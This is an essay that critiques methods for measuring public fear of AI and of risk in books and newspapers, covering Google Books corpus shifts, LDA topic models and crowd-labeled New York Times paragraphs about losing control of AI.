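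The balance between the two lists also reversed in the New York Times, which a change in Google's sources can't explain. But the reversal was much smaller there, at 50% compared with a factor of three in the books, according to DeDeo's *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition* (2022). DeDeo then tried almost the same lists on three more newspapers. In the Guardian, rationality words peaked in the 1950s, thirty years too early. They peaked around the 1980s in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and the Santa Fe New Mexican, but then declined less than in the New York Times. None of the three showed the acceleration after 2000 seen in the books.

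The comparison with Google searches is even weaker evidence. For each of the 5,000 words, Scheffer and colleagues correlated its trend in books from 2004 to 2019 with its trend in searches. They then paired the words at random 1,000 times to see how often unrelated trends would agree. True pairs had positive correlations more often than random pairs did. *Intuition is back* (2022), an article in the Wageningen University magazine Resource, calls this a "strong correlation", but a result can be better than chance and still be weak. If the 5,000 words were independent, agreement on 52% of them would stand out from a chance level of 50%, yet books and searches would still disagree on almost half the words. Even perfect agreement would show only that people search for the subjects they find in books, not how they feel about them.

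The linguist Kun Sun offered a rival explanation for the newspaper trend, arguing that written English has simply become more like speech. Scheffer and colleagues replied in *Reply to Sun* (2022) that formal words began to fall at the end of the Second World War, well before 1980. They granted that Sun's informal words follow their curve closely and that several trends in language may be intertwined. If Sun is even partly right, words like "afraid" and "scared" could become more common in print without anyone being more afraid.

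### Reading an AI-fear curve that rises after 2000

This problem probably affects measures of AI fear more than measures of distorted thinking, because machines that turn on their makers are a stock plot in fiction. Suppose a phrase about murderous robots is ten times as common in fiction as in other books, and fiction grows from 5% to 35% of the text. The phrase's overall frequency then nearly triples, even if novelists and other writers each use it as often as before. By the reply's estimate, the distortion phrases would rise by 16%.

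Dividing by mentions of AI, as Fast and Horvitz did with newspaper articles, would increase the distortion in Google Books. If "artificial intelligence" is ten times as common outside fiction, the same shift toward fiction lowers its frequency by 28%. The ratio of robot phrases to mentions of AI would then rise fourfold, making it look as though writing about AI had become far more fearful.

An analyst could use only the fiction set, so that fiction's share of the corpus no longer matters. *Ousiometrics* (2026), a study of word meanings, does this but still describes Google Books as problematic. The kinds of novels in the set may also have changed when publishers began to supply them. Nonfiction is a better place to look for sincere warnings, provided the analyst can keep the sources constant before and after 2000.

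The date of a rise can be as misleading as its size. If a curve turns upward between 2000 and 2007, the cause may be the change in Google's sources during those years, but an analyst could easily find an event in AI from the same period to explain it. The 2009 version of the corpus offers a partial check because it has a different mix of genres. Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern in it, which supports the reversal around 1980. But that version ends too early to test changes in the 2010s, when a rise in fear of AI would be most interesting.

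The null model could also work well if the analyst replaced the random phrases with ones that have nothing to do with AI but are about as common as the AI phrases and as typical of fiction. If phrases about shipwrecks and ghosts rise as steeply as phrases about murderous robots, the most likely explanation is that Google added more novels.

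## Two centuries of the word "risk"

*A brief history of risk* (Li, Hills and Hertwig, 2020) traces public discourse through the single word "risk", where Bollen and colleagues tracked 241 phrases. It looks for signs that modern Western countries are, as the sociologist Ulrich Beck argued, "risk societies", preoccupied with dangers of their own making. Li, Hills and Hertwig searched two centuries of books, partly because data on how afraid people are don't go back that far.

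In Google Books, "risk" has become about four times as frequent since the 1950s, rising steeply from about 1970. French, German, Italian and Spanish books show similar increases. But "danger" and "fear" declined steadily over the two centuries, and "hazard" stayed level at a low frequency. A researcher who applied the same method to "danger" in the same books could have reported that English-speaking society was growing calmer.

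Li and colleagues concluded from this that "risk" had become a central concept, but they saw no sign that public discourse had turned darker in general. One possible reason is that writers replaced "danger" with "risk". A doctor who once warned of the "danger of infection" may now write about the "risk of infection" with no more alarm than before. This can't easily explain the whole rise, since "danger" was already declining long before "risk" began to rise sharply.

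Li and colleagues also measured how pleasant the words near "risk" were. They used a list of 13,915 English words, each rated for pleasantness by about 30 people, and averaged the ratings of the neighboring words in each year. In the early 1800s, the words around "risk" were more pleasant than those around "danger", "fear", "hazard" or "death". By the end of the twentieth century, they were less pleasant than those around "danger", "hazard" or "death".

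Li and colleagues were puzzled that the words around "risk" became so negative while its meaning moved toward measuring and preventing harm. Medical writing could explain both. The phrase "lowers the risk of disease" is good news, but "disease" is an unpleasant word, so it makes the words around "risk" more negative on average. Li and colleagues proposed instead that people tend to pass on the bad side of a story and drop the good side. In an experiment they cite, a balanced account of nuclear power became more negative as it passed from person to person. Under either explanation, the words around "risk" can become more negative without writers being more worried.

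### How far the meaning moved

A word count assumes that the word means roughly the same thing throughout. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing the company each word kept in 1820 and in 2000. For every pair of common words, they used a score for how much more often the two occur within five words of each other than chance would predict:

score = max(0, log [p(both words together) / (p(first word) × p(second word))])

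The score is 0 if "risk" and "cancer" occur together no more often than chance, and log 4 if they occur together four times as often as chance. Each word has a list of scores, one for every other word, which a standard technique compresses to 300 numbers. After aligning the lists from different years, the researchers can compute the cosine similarity between a word's list in 1820 and its list in 2000. A result of 1 means that the word appears in the same contexts in both years, and 0 means that its contexts no longer overlap.

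| Word | Google Books | Corpus of Historical American English |
|---|---|---|
| risk | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| hazard | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| fear | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| danger | 0.61 | 0.81 |

*The Macroscope* (Li, Engelthaler and colleagues, 2019) gives benchmarks for 1850 to 2000. "Happy" scores 0.74. "Car", which once meant a horse-drawn wagon, scores 0.47, and "broadcast", which once meant scattering seed by hand, scores 0.08. So "risk" seems to have changed more than "car", though its score covers a period thirty years longer. The exact values are not very reliable, since "fear" and "danger" each differ by about 0.2 between the two corpora, but "risk" has the lowest score in both.

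In the American corpus, the words closest in use to "risk" in 1820 included "danger", "expense" and "loss". By 2000 they included "cancer", "diabetes" and "disease". The fourfold rise therefore spans a change in how the word was used, from a term merchants might apply to a cargo to one epidemiologists apply to a population.

When researchers in another project asked people for the first word that "risk" brings to mind, the most popular answers included "danger", "game", "reward", "gamble" and "money", none of which is medical. Li and colleagues argue that text is the better guide because it shows where people actually find the word appropriate, and because unrelated factors, such as how common a word is, can affect free-association answers. That is a reasonable defense for studying how writers use a word. Using text to measure public concern calls for more caution, because what people write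 about "risk" seems to differ from what most of them think of when they hear it.

### The changing vocabulary of AI fear

Fear of AI has gone by more names than fear of disease. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI, traces the idea from Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920 to Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Čapek's play introduced the word "robot", so a search for "robot" misses Butler, who wrote about machines. Wiener worried about whether "the purpose put into the machine" would match what people want, and his phrase contains none of the usual search terms. A search for "superintelligence" would also miss the mathematician I. J. Good's warning in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine".

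The newer terms came in quick succession. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an essay on "existential risks" in 2002, and the University of Cambridge gained a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. According to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller, and that October Elon Musk guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat". A search for "existential risk" would miss Musk's remark because he said "threat". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says long-term worries about AI had reached the mainstream media by then, and uses "AI safety" as the umbrella term for research on them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds the "control problem" and the "alignment problem", which writers often confuse.

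These dates show when each term was available, which can be years before ordinary writers started using it. The bestseller and Musk's remark make 2014 a plausible start for the wider use of "superintelligence" and "existential" in writing about AI, but only counts of each term could confirm it. Even then, some of the rise in "superintelligence" would come from reviews and advertisements of the book with that title. Even if the fear behind a new term is a century old, the term's frequency starts near zero and can only rise at first.

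The older terms don't have fixed meanings either. "Robot" now also covers vacuum cleaners and factory arms. "Loss of control" can refer to a car on an icy road, and even in writing about AI it has two meanings. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) distinguishes losing local control, when the people responsible for a system can no longer control it, from losing general control, when nobody can. An AI catastrophe would usually involve the second, but many ordinary accidents involve the first. The New York Times articles that Fast and Horvitz studied connected "artificial intelligence" with chess in 1997, search engines in 2006 and driverless cars in 2016.

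Similarity scores would be hard to compute for most of these terms. The method covers only the 50,000 most common single words, so "existential risk" and "loss of control" have no score of their own. It also needs many examples of each word. Li and colleagues started from 1820 because "risk" was too rare in the American corpus of the 1810s to give stable results, and "superintelligence" was far rarer than that for most of its history. A more practical approach is to read a sample of texts from each decade, collect the words writers used for the fear, and plot each term separately before adding any together.

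### How the topic model works

To find out which dangers writers had in mind, Li and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known kind of topic model. LDA treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A topic about war might give "battle" a probability of 3% and "portfolio" a probability close to zero. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and assumes that the writer chose each word by drawing a topic from that mixture, then drawing a word from that topic.

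Nobody writes like this, but the assumption lets a computer work backward from the words to the topics. One common way of doing so, called Gibbs sampling, runs as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the number of topics.
2. The program assigns every word in every document to a random topic.
3. It takes each word in turn and draws a new topic for it. The chance of each topic is proportional to the topic's share of the document multiplied by the word's share of the topic.
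4. It repeats the third step many times, until the overall pattern settles.

Suppose the word "exposure" occurs in a document that is 30% about topic A and 10% about topic B, and that it makes up 2% of topic A and 3% of topic B. The weights are 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for topic A and 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 for topic B, so if there are no other topics, the program assigns the word to topic A two times out of three. Over many rounds, words that occur in the same documents end up in the same topics. The program doesn't name the topics, so the researcher reads the top words in each one and decides what it is about.

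Li and colleagues took every five-word sequence in Google Books that starts or ends with "risk". They combined all the sequences from each year into a single document to encourage the model to find what distinguishes one year from another. Their trends from 1850 to 2008 are therefore based on 159 very long documents.

With only one document per year, the model can group words simply because they were common in the same years. The top words of what Li and colleagues call the nuclear topic are "nuclear", "carcinogenic", "patient" and "infant". These may come from books about radiation and birth defects, or from unrelated books on reactors and childbirth published in the same decade. The model has no information to distinguish these cases. The same design applied to the 2020s could easily put "chatbot" and "lockdown" in one topic.

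To name the topics, Li and colleagues ranked words by a relevance score, which gives equal weight to how common a word is in the topic and how much more common it is there than elsewhere:

relevance = ½ log P(word in topic) + ½ log [P(word in topic) / P(word overall)]

They also needed to know whether a topic was about risk at all, since some topics just collect words that occur everywhere. For this they computed a specificity score:

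specificity = sum over words of (the word's share of the topic's relevance × its frequency near "risk" / its frequency in the whole corpus)

If a topic had two equally relevant words, one 40 times as common near "risk" as elsewhere and the other twice as common, its specificity would be 21. A topic that reflects the corpus in general would score around 1. All 15 topics from Google Books scored between 50 and 650. This is good evidence that the topics are related to the word "risk", but a textbook table of risk factors raises the score as much as an expression of alarm does.

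### From war to disease

Three of the 15 topics concern war. The first dominated the second half of the nineteenth century, the second peaked during the world wars, and the third peaked during the Vietnam War. The nuclear topic peaked around 1985, which Li and colleagues connect with Cold War weapons and the growth of nuclear power. Five health topics emerged from the 1970s on and are now the most prominent. Two topics on HIV and AIDS appeared within two years of the first American diagnosis in 1981. They peaked around 1995, as did American deaths from the disease, and declined after 2000.

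The AIDS topics are the best evidence that the method responds to real events. They also appeared very quickly for books, which suggests that medical reports and conference volumes supplied much of the early text. Other topics look academic too. The main words of one include "equilibrium" and "journal", and another includes "Ulrich", "Beck" and "modernity". Scholars discussing the theory of the risk society therefore helped to raise the frequency of "risk", and Li and colleagues then found that rise consistent with the theory.

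A topic's size in any year is its share of that year's words near "risk". The shares add up to 100%, so one topic can shrink just because another grows. Suppose that text near "risk" makes up 100 of every million words in 1985 and 150 in 2005, and that the nuclear topic falls from 15% to 10% of it. People would have written 15 words per million on nuclear risk in both years, but the chart would show a decline of a third. An AI topic could similarly shrink during a pandemic even if people wrote as much about AI as before.

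### Checks against other texts

Because Google Books contains a growing number of scientific texts, Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis in the genre-balanced Corpus of Historical American English, where fiction makes up 48–55% of every decade. There too, "risk" rose and its meaning changed more than that of the other three words. The growing number of journals in Google Books therefore probably didn't produce the whole rise. The check doesn't rule out a shift within genres, such as newspapers printing more health news. They also didn't repeat the analysis of pleasant and unpleasant words in this corpus, so medical texts could still account for much of that result.

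They fitted 20 topics to New York Times articles that mention "risk" or "risks" more than twice, selected from the 1.8 million published from 1987 to 2007. This time they treated each article as a separate document. The main categories from the books reappeared, including nuclear risk, cancer and AIDS. Six of the 20 topics scored close to 1 or lower on specificity, and the war topics also scored low.

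The agreement supports the categories, because newspaper articles are very different from five-word excerpts from books. It can't confirm the dates, because the newspaper data begin in 1987, after the nuclear topic had peaked and decades after "risk" began to rise. Li and colleagues also tested their labels by choosing new words for each category, such as "Soviet" and "invasion" for war, and checking that these belonged to the expected topics. They did, but the researchers had chosen the words after seeing the topics and when they peaked, so the test was not hard to pass.

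They concluded that the categories of risk in public discourse follow real threats, from violent death to chronic disease. The comparison with AIDS deaths supports this for at least one danger. But the study included no surveys of worry, so its data could not show whether people feared nuclear war more in 1962 than in 1985.

### Do the topics mean anything to people?

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of a topic model's word lists. They showed people five top words from a topic plus one intruder from another topic, and asked which word didn't belong. Most people can easily pick out "apple" from a list of farm animals and pets. But when one topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven out of eight people chose "taxis", which was one of the model's own words for the topic and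 not the intruder. In a second test, the researchers showed people the beginning of an article with four topics and asked which topic didn't belong.

Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The type that was usually best at predicting unseen text produced the topics that made the least sense to people. Good statistical fit is therefore poor evidence that a topic is meaningful. The first test would be worth trying on the nuclear topic, where people might well pick "infant" as the intruder.

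Few researchers run such tests. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) checked forty papers that introduced newer topic models and found none that used human judges systematically. The papers relied on automatic scores based on how often a topic's words occur together. Hoyle and colleagues showed that one model can come out ahead on these scores when people see no clear difference between the models. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) still describes human evaluation as scarce and names its cost as a main obstacle.

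Even a topic that makes sense may have the wrong label. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, give the example of a topic that could be about either "healthcare" or "reproductive rights". A finding that female politicians talk about it more would mean quite different things under the two labels. More than half of the 20 articles they reviewed from leading political science journals gave readers only word lists as evidence of what the topics meant. Li and colleagues did well by that standard, since they also compared their topics with a second corpus and with outside events. Readers couldn't tell from top words like "robot", "human", "destroy" and "control" alone whether a topic contains warnings or film reviews.

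*Beyond standardization* (Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 789 studies and found no sign that researchers were settling on a common way to validate topic models. It argues that no single standard could work, because a model good for summarizing documents may be bad for tracking themes over time. That seems right, but it also means that researchers who use a topic to measure fear need to compare it with another measure of fear. Only 22% of the studies checked their topics against outside information such as theory, real events or how people sorted the texts.

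### How many topics?

Li and colleagues used 15 topics for the books and 20 for the newspaper, and gave no reason for either number. The choice can greatly affect the results. In *Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models*, Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues (2022) generated artificial texts from 12 known topics, then applied several standard methods for choosing the number. One method typically gave 2, another 9, a third 12 and a fourth 32, the highest number allowed. With 2 topics the model recovered only 17% of the original topics, while with 32 it recovered them all, but only 38% of its topics matched an original one.

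Hills and Miani found that similar topics survive small changes in the number of topics, but this doesn't show that they survive differences as large as these. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* (2018) is less reassuring even about small changes, reporting that LDA was more sensitive to them than a simpler statistical method was. The study of risk might have merged nuclear power with cancer if it had used fewer topics, or split reactors and bombs into separate topics, perhaps with different peak years, if it had used more.

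Results can also change when only the random starting point differs. *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (2016) describes two LDA runs on posts from a programming forum. For 25 of the 40 topics, the closest match in the second run shared 55% or less of the top words. Trends may be more stable than the topics' word lists, though. *Thematic Analysis of 18 Years of PERC Proceedings using Natural Language Processing* (2020), a study of physics education papers, combined the results of 500 runs and then repeated the procedure twice. One topic changed in one of the repeats, but the large trends over time stayed similar.

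A result can be repeatable and still be wrong. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 artificial corpora from known topics and fitted LDA to each one 50 times. The fitted topics were generally more similar across runs than they were to the true topics. If a researcher reran a model of AI fear and got the same curve, that would show that the measure was reliable, but not that it was valid.

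Fear of an AI catastrophe is especially hard for a topic model to track because it was so rare in the New York Times articles that Fast and Horvitz studied. A model with 15 or 20 topics for the whole newspaper would almost certainly assign the few relevant paragraphs to a broad topic such as computers or films, which would hide any rise or fall in their number. Having people label each paragraph avoids this problem.

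## Fear of losing control of AI in the New York Times, 1986 to 2016

Fast and Horvitz had people read and label the text instead of fitting a topic model. They collected every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million, and split the articles into paragraphs. They chose paragraphs over sentences because a sentence often refers to AI only as "it", and over whole articles because a person labeling a whole article can miss the one relevant passage. A little over 8,000 paragraphs matched their search terms.

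The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Three workers labeled each paragraph for 15 cents apiece, and the whole job cost $3,825. They rated how closely the paragraph related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, each on a five-point scale. They also marked which, if any, of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. The hopes ranged from better healthcare to people merging with machines in a good way. The concerns were loss of control, lost jobs, military uses, machines without ethics, slow progress, a harmful merging of people and machines, and a harmful "singularity", meaning a runaway acceleration of technology.

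The loss-of-control label doesn't quite match fear of an AI catastrophe. Fast and Horvitz illustrated it with Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but also with *Ex Machina*, in which a single robot escapes from its maker's house without causing a catastrophe. A paragraph about AI replacing or killing humanity could go under the "harmful singularity" label instead. A researcher who wanted to track fear of AI catastrophe would need some of the paragraphs under each label.

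### More fear in mostly cheerful coverage

When AI coverage began rising sharply in late 2009, the numbers of optimistic and pessimistic articles both increased. Over the full thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

The share of AI articles that voiced fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. This did not darken the overall tone because the fear was so rare, with 231 mentions making up about 3% of the paragraphs. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also became more common, as did hopes for healthcare. Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988, when the AI industry was shrinking after failing to deliver what it had promised.

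Fast and Horvitz took the rise in fears about control and ethics as a sign of "an increase in public belief" that people may soon be able to build dangerous AI. But two of the articles they quote describe the fears of a much smaller group. One, from 2009, covers a debate among computer scientists, on a panel Horvitz co-chaired, over whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The other, from 2015, explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking worry about AI. Both articles would count the same whether or not the newspaper's readers shared these fears.

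### How many of the 231 mentions were real?

The three workers often disagreed, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many votes a label needed. They tested the options on one concern, military applications, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had marked with it. This gave them each rule's precision, the share of the paragraphs it labels that express the concern. They also estimated each rule's recall, the share of all paragraphs expressing the concern that it labels. The last column of the table applies the same rates to losing control.

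| Votes required | Precision | Estimated recall | Mentions of losing control at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 231, of which 44 are false |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 110 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 34 |

They accepted a single vote because many of the hopes and concerns were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to plot. If the rates for military applications also apply here, 187 of the 231 mentions are real. An average year then has about six real mentions and one or two false ones. Requiring two votes would leave fewer than four mentions a year.

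The recall of 1.00 is true by definition, because Fast and Horvitz only checked paragraphs that a worker had already marked. They acknowledged that it is higher than the true recall. The other figures in the table allow a rough guess at what all three workers missed. Suppose each worker spots a real case with probability p, independently of the other two. Among the cases that at least one worker spots, the share with two or more votes is

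[3p²(1 − p) + p³] / [1 − (1 − p)³]

This comes to 0.59 when p is about 0.52. Each worker would catch only about half of the real cases, and all three would miss 0.48³ of them, or about 11%. About 23 mentions of losing control would therefore have gone unmarked. The real number is probably higher, because some warnings are subtler and harder to spot than others. Loss of control is also a vaguer idea than a robot soldier, so workers may have made more mistakes of both kinds.

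If such mistakes happen at a steady rate, they make a real rise look smaller rather than create a false one. The 44 false mentions would be about 0.6% of the paragraphs that don't voice the fear. Suppose real warnings rose from 1% of paragraphs to 4%. With false mentions included, the marked share would rise from about 1.6% to 4.5%, so a fourfold increase would look like a threefold one. The trend is less reliable if the error rate changed. For example, articles about drones and driverless cars became more common during these years, and some workers may have marked any machine that acts on its own as out of control.

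Fast and Horvitz counted an article as voicing a fear if at least one of its paragraphs did, which could also have produced some of the rise. If every AI paragraph has a 3% chance of being marked as fearful, an article with two AI paragraphs has a 5.9% chance and an article with four has an 11.5% chance. The share of fearful articles would therefore grow if journalists wrote about AI at greater length.

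The figure for the 1980s is especially uncertain because the data cover only four years of that decade. For example, if workers marked two of 100 AI articles as mentioning loss of control in one year and 6% in a later year, the share would have tripled. But the real rise would be sixfold if one of the two early articles was a false alarm, or twofold if the workers had missed one. The newspaper probably did come to mention loss of control more often, but "more than triple" is a rough estimate.

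A checker could measure the error rates directly instead of borrowing them from military applications. The dataset is a small download from Microsoft's *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and one person could read the 231 marked paragraphs in an afternoon. Finding the missed cases would take much longer. If there are 23 among the nearly 8,000 unmarked paragraphs, a checker would have to read more than 300 paragraphs, on average, to find one.

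### The comparison with Reddit

Fast and Horvitz wrote that whether the newspaper's trends apply to the public at large is "difficult to answer directly", so they looked for indirect evidence on Reddit, a large collection of online forums. They used the labeled newspaper paragraphs to train a classifier that estimates the probability that a text expresses fear of losing control. The classifier used the words in each text, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts. They ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and counted those with an estimated probability of at least 90%. The share of posts expressing the fear changed in much the same way as the newspaper's share in those years.

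In a sample of 100 posts, the classifier's precision was 0.8. If it had marked all 100 as fearful, its true precision would probably lie between 0.71 and 0.87. Fast and Horvitz reported no recall for Reddit, and the 90% threshold suggests that the classifier missed many fearful posts. These omissions matter little if it missed the same proportion every year, but a single precision figure for six years can't show that it did.

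Fear of losing control of AI was most common in the newspaper's recent articles, so the classifier may have learned to treat names like "Musk" and "Hawking" as signs of fear. It would then find few worried posts from 2010, when neither name had much to do with AI, even if Reddit users were already worried and said so in other words.

The newspaper and Reddit also respond to the same events. When Musk warns about AI, the newspaper reports it, and Reddit users share the article and argue about it. Both series rise, even if none of these people become more worried. Reddit's users aren't a random sample of the public. Agreement between the two series does make it less likely that the rise came only from the newspaper editors' choices, but it covers only six of the thirty years, so it can't support the comparison with the 1980s.

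Fast and Horvitz called the Reddit result "some evidence" that their findings hold outside the newspaper, which is fair if it means other people were writing about the same fear. They also hoped future polls would measure the same hopes and concerns directly.

### More newspapers and trained readers

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, objected that a study of one newspaper was too narrow. They sampled 399 articles published in five American papers between January 2009 and September 2018, and trained three graduate students to label them. The labels had a reliability score of 0.8. Threats from AI reached a record share of the coverage in 2018, which suggests that alarm kept growing after the earlier study ended.

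The new sample was not fully independent, because 1,475 of the 2,485 articles that Chuan and colleagues drew from came from the New York Times. It also included only four articles from 2009, compared with about 140 from 2018, so a single article could move the 2009 share by 25 percentage points. Articles tended to mention threats to human existence only vaguely and to discuss misuse and job losses in more detail.

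Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, read 1,039 articles on AI and automation published in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. They too found more optimism than pessimism. They sorted the articles by frame, the angle from which each presents its subject. Their "Kasparov syndrome" frame, presumably named after the chess champion who lost to a computer, covers a possible loss of control, while "Frankenstein monster" covers control that people have already lost. Both frames include machines taking people's jobs, so an increase in either could just reflect more articles about unemployment.

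In 2021, a panel of researchers wrote in AI100's *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved* that the public was starting to move beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears" toward worries about discrimination, inequality and jobs. The panel cited surveys of general attitudes to AI but gave no figures for this shift.

### Did the trend continue after ChatGPT?

Nobody seems to have continued the loss-of-control series with the same labels. Several studies have measured related things since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but their results are mixed.

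The clearest increase is in talk of danger in general. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*) collected 5,846 articles that 18 free news sites published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They used a program that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

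Longer articles could account for part of that increase, since the average article mentioned AI a third more often after the release. But length doesn't explain why danger-related situations also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the situations the program identified. Two people then read 200 sentences about danger from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other judged that it was in 31% and 67.5%.

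Much of this increase concerned fraud and abuse, such as email scams and cheating on exams. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these sentences may refer to catastrophe, but a phrase like "the dangers of AI" is too vague to tell. Ryazanov and colleagues also left out the New York Times because it charges for access, so their results can't extend the original series.

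*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) did include the New York Times, and its results were different. It scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American papers over almost exactly the same twelve months. The New York Times ran nearly eleven times as many AI headlines after the release as before, yet its score for "AI anxiety" fell. Scores also fell at every other national paper except Spain's El País. The score combines nine features of a headline. One is whether it mentions dangers such as AI escaping human control, but others include question marks, pronouns and how few people or places it names. A paper's score can therefore fall because its editors write headlines differently.

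The same study seems to show a composition effect. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that anxiety rose by 61% across the pooled headlines of the five regional papers, but it rose by less than that in at least four of the papers individually. La Voz de Galicia, which had the least anxious headlines, only doubled its AI headlines, while the Manchester Evening News, which had the most anxious, ran 27 times as many as before. The pooled figure rose partly because the Manchester Evening News came to supply a larger share of the headlines.

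Studies that separate catastrophe from other AI dangers suggest that it remained a minor theme in news coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased most from January 2023, while articles about long-term risks, including one that accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased more modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that existential threats made up 9.0% of coverage of AI risks from Europe and the Middle East, and less everywhere else. Williams (2025) read 300 articles from 2024 in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, and found that they mostly raised fears about problems like disinformation and lost jobs.

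Fear of catastrophe hadn't disappeared from the New York Times. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of the Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023. All three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.39 million tweets and interviews with AI professionals. They identified three main debates, one of which includes whether to slow AI down. They caution that the people who wrote these texts don't represent the population.

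The number of New York Times articles that voice fear of losing control of AI has almost certainly grown. AI headlines have increased elevenfold, so the share of articles voicing the fear would have to drop by about 90% for the number to stay the same. Whether the share also kept rising is unknown. Finding out would take three readings each of another 8,500 paragraphs, which would cost less than $4,000 at the rates Fast and Horvitz paid.

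## News counts when the volume of publishing changes

When news outlets start publishing much more about AI, the same articles can support both the claim that talk of catastrophe is surging and the claim that it is fading. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Year A | Year B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 times as many |
| Articles on AI | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9 times as many |
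| Articles on AI catastrophe | 100 | 450 | 4.5 times as many |
| Catastrophe articles as a share of all news | 0.1% | 0.3% | tripled |
| Catastrophe articles as a share of AI news | 10% | 5% | halved |

The raw count of catastrophe articles rose 4.5 times because three other things changed, and their effects multiply:

growth in the count = growth in all news × growth in AI's share of the news × growth in catastrophe's share of AI news

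4.5 = 1.5 × 6 × 0.5

Only the last factor describes what journalists write once they have chosen AI as their subject, and it fell by half.

The raw count shows how much material on AI catastrophe is available. As in the first section's example, the share of all news shows how often an ordinary reader comes across the subject, and the share of AI news shows the tone of AI coverage. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen articles a day would see about 4 on AI catastrophe over year A and 11 over year B. Someone who reads 100 articles about AI each year would see 10 on catastrophe in year A and 5 in year B.

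The share of AI news that warns of catastrophe can also fall when journalists publish as many warnings as before, because coverage of product launches adds to the total. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes British research from 2018 in which nearly 60% of articles on AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. Suppose 600 of year A's 1,000 AI articles were of this kind. If a rise in launches doubled that number and other coverage stayed the same, there would be 1,600 AI articles, and the catastrophe share would drop from 10% to about 6%.

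Something like this probably happened in early 2023. CJR, a magazine about journalism, found that online coverage of ChatGPT picked up only in January and February, a month or two after its release. Around that time, Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and Google announced a rival. CNBC, a business channel, covered ChatGPT more than any other television channel.

The difference between a count and a share is large in real data too. As the previous section described, Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of AI articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. The average number of AI articles per month rose from 132 to 842. (The paper's abstract calls this a tenfold increase, but it is a little over sixfold.) The number of articles with danger-related language therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377, a 7.6-fold increase, while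 their share of AI news grew by less than a fifth. These articles' share of all news is unknown, because the researchers collected only articles that matched AI-related search terms.

Some of the sixfold increase may come from how the articles were found. The study used Google Search and reports signs that the search engine favors recent pages. The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the data date from before the release, and all five Indian sites increased their AI coverage about tenfold, while BuzzFeed's tripled. If the sites that grew most also had the highest danger shares, part of the overall rise in that share comes from the change in the mix of outlets.

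### What a news database contains

Most researchers search a database instead of collecting newspapers themselves. Nexis is a subscription archive of text licensed from publishers. Media Cloud is an open-source collection of online news. GDELT monitors news sites around the world and returns links to articles that match a keyword.

None of these databases covers a fixed set of outlets. A newspaper can leave a licensed archive when its contract ends. A collection of websites grows when its operators add sites, and shrinks when sites close or block the operators' software. The 50,000 extra articles in year B could therefore mean that newspapers published more, or only that the database added outlets. If the new outlets were technology magazines, AI's share of the news would also rise.

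A simple check is to search for a word that has nothing to do with AI, such as "Tuesday". If its count jumps in the same month as the count for AI, the database has probably changed. Researchers can also limit the search to outlets that the database covers for the whole period. This makes the trend more reliable, but it leaves out new websites, where many readers may have gone.

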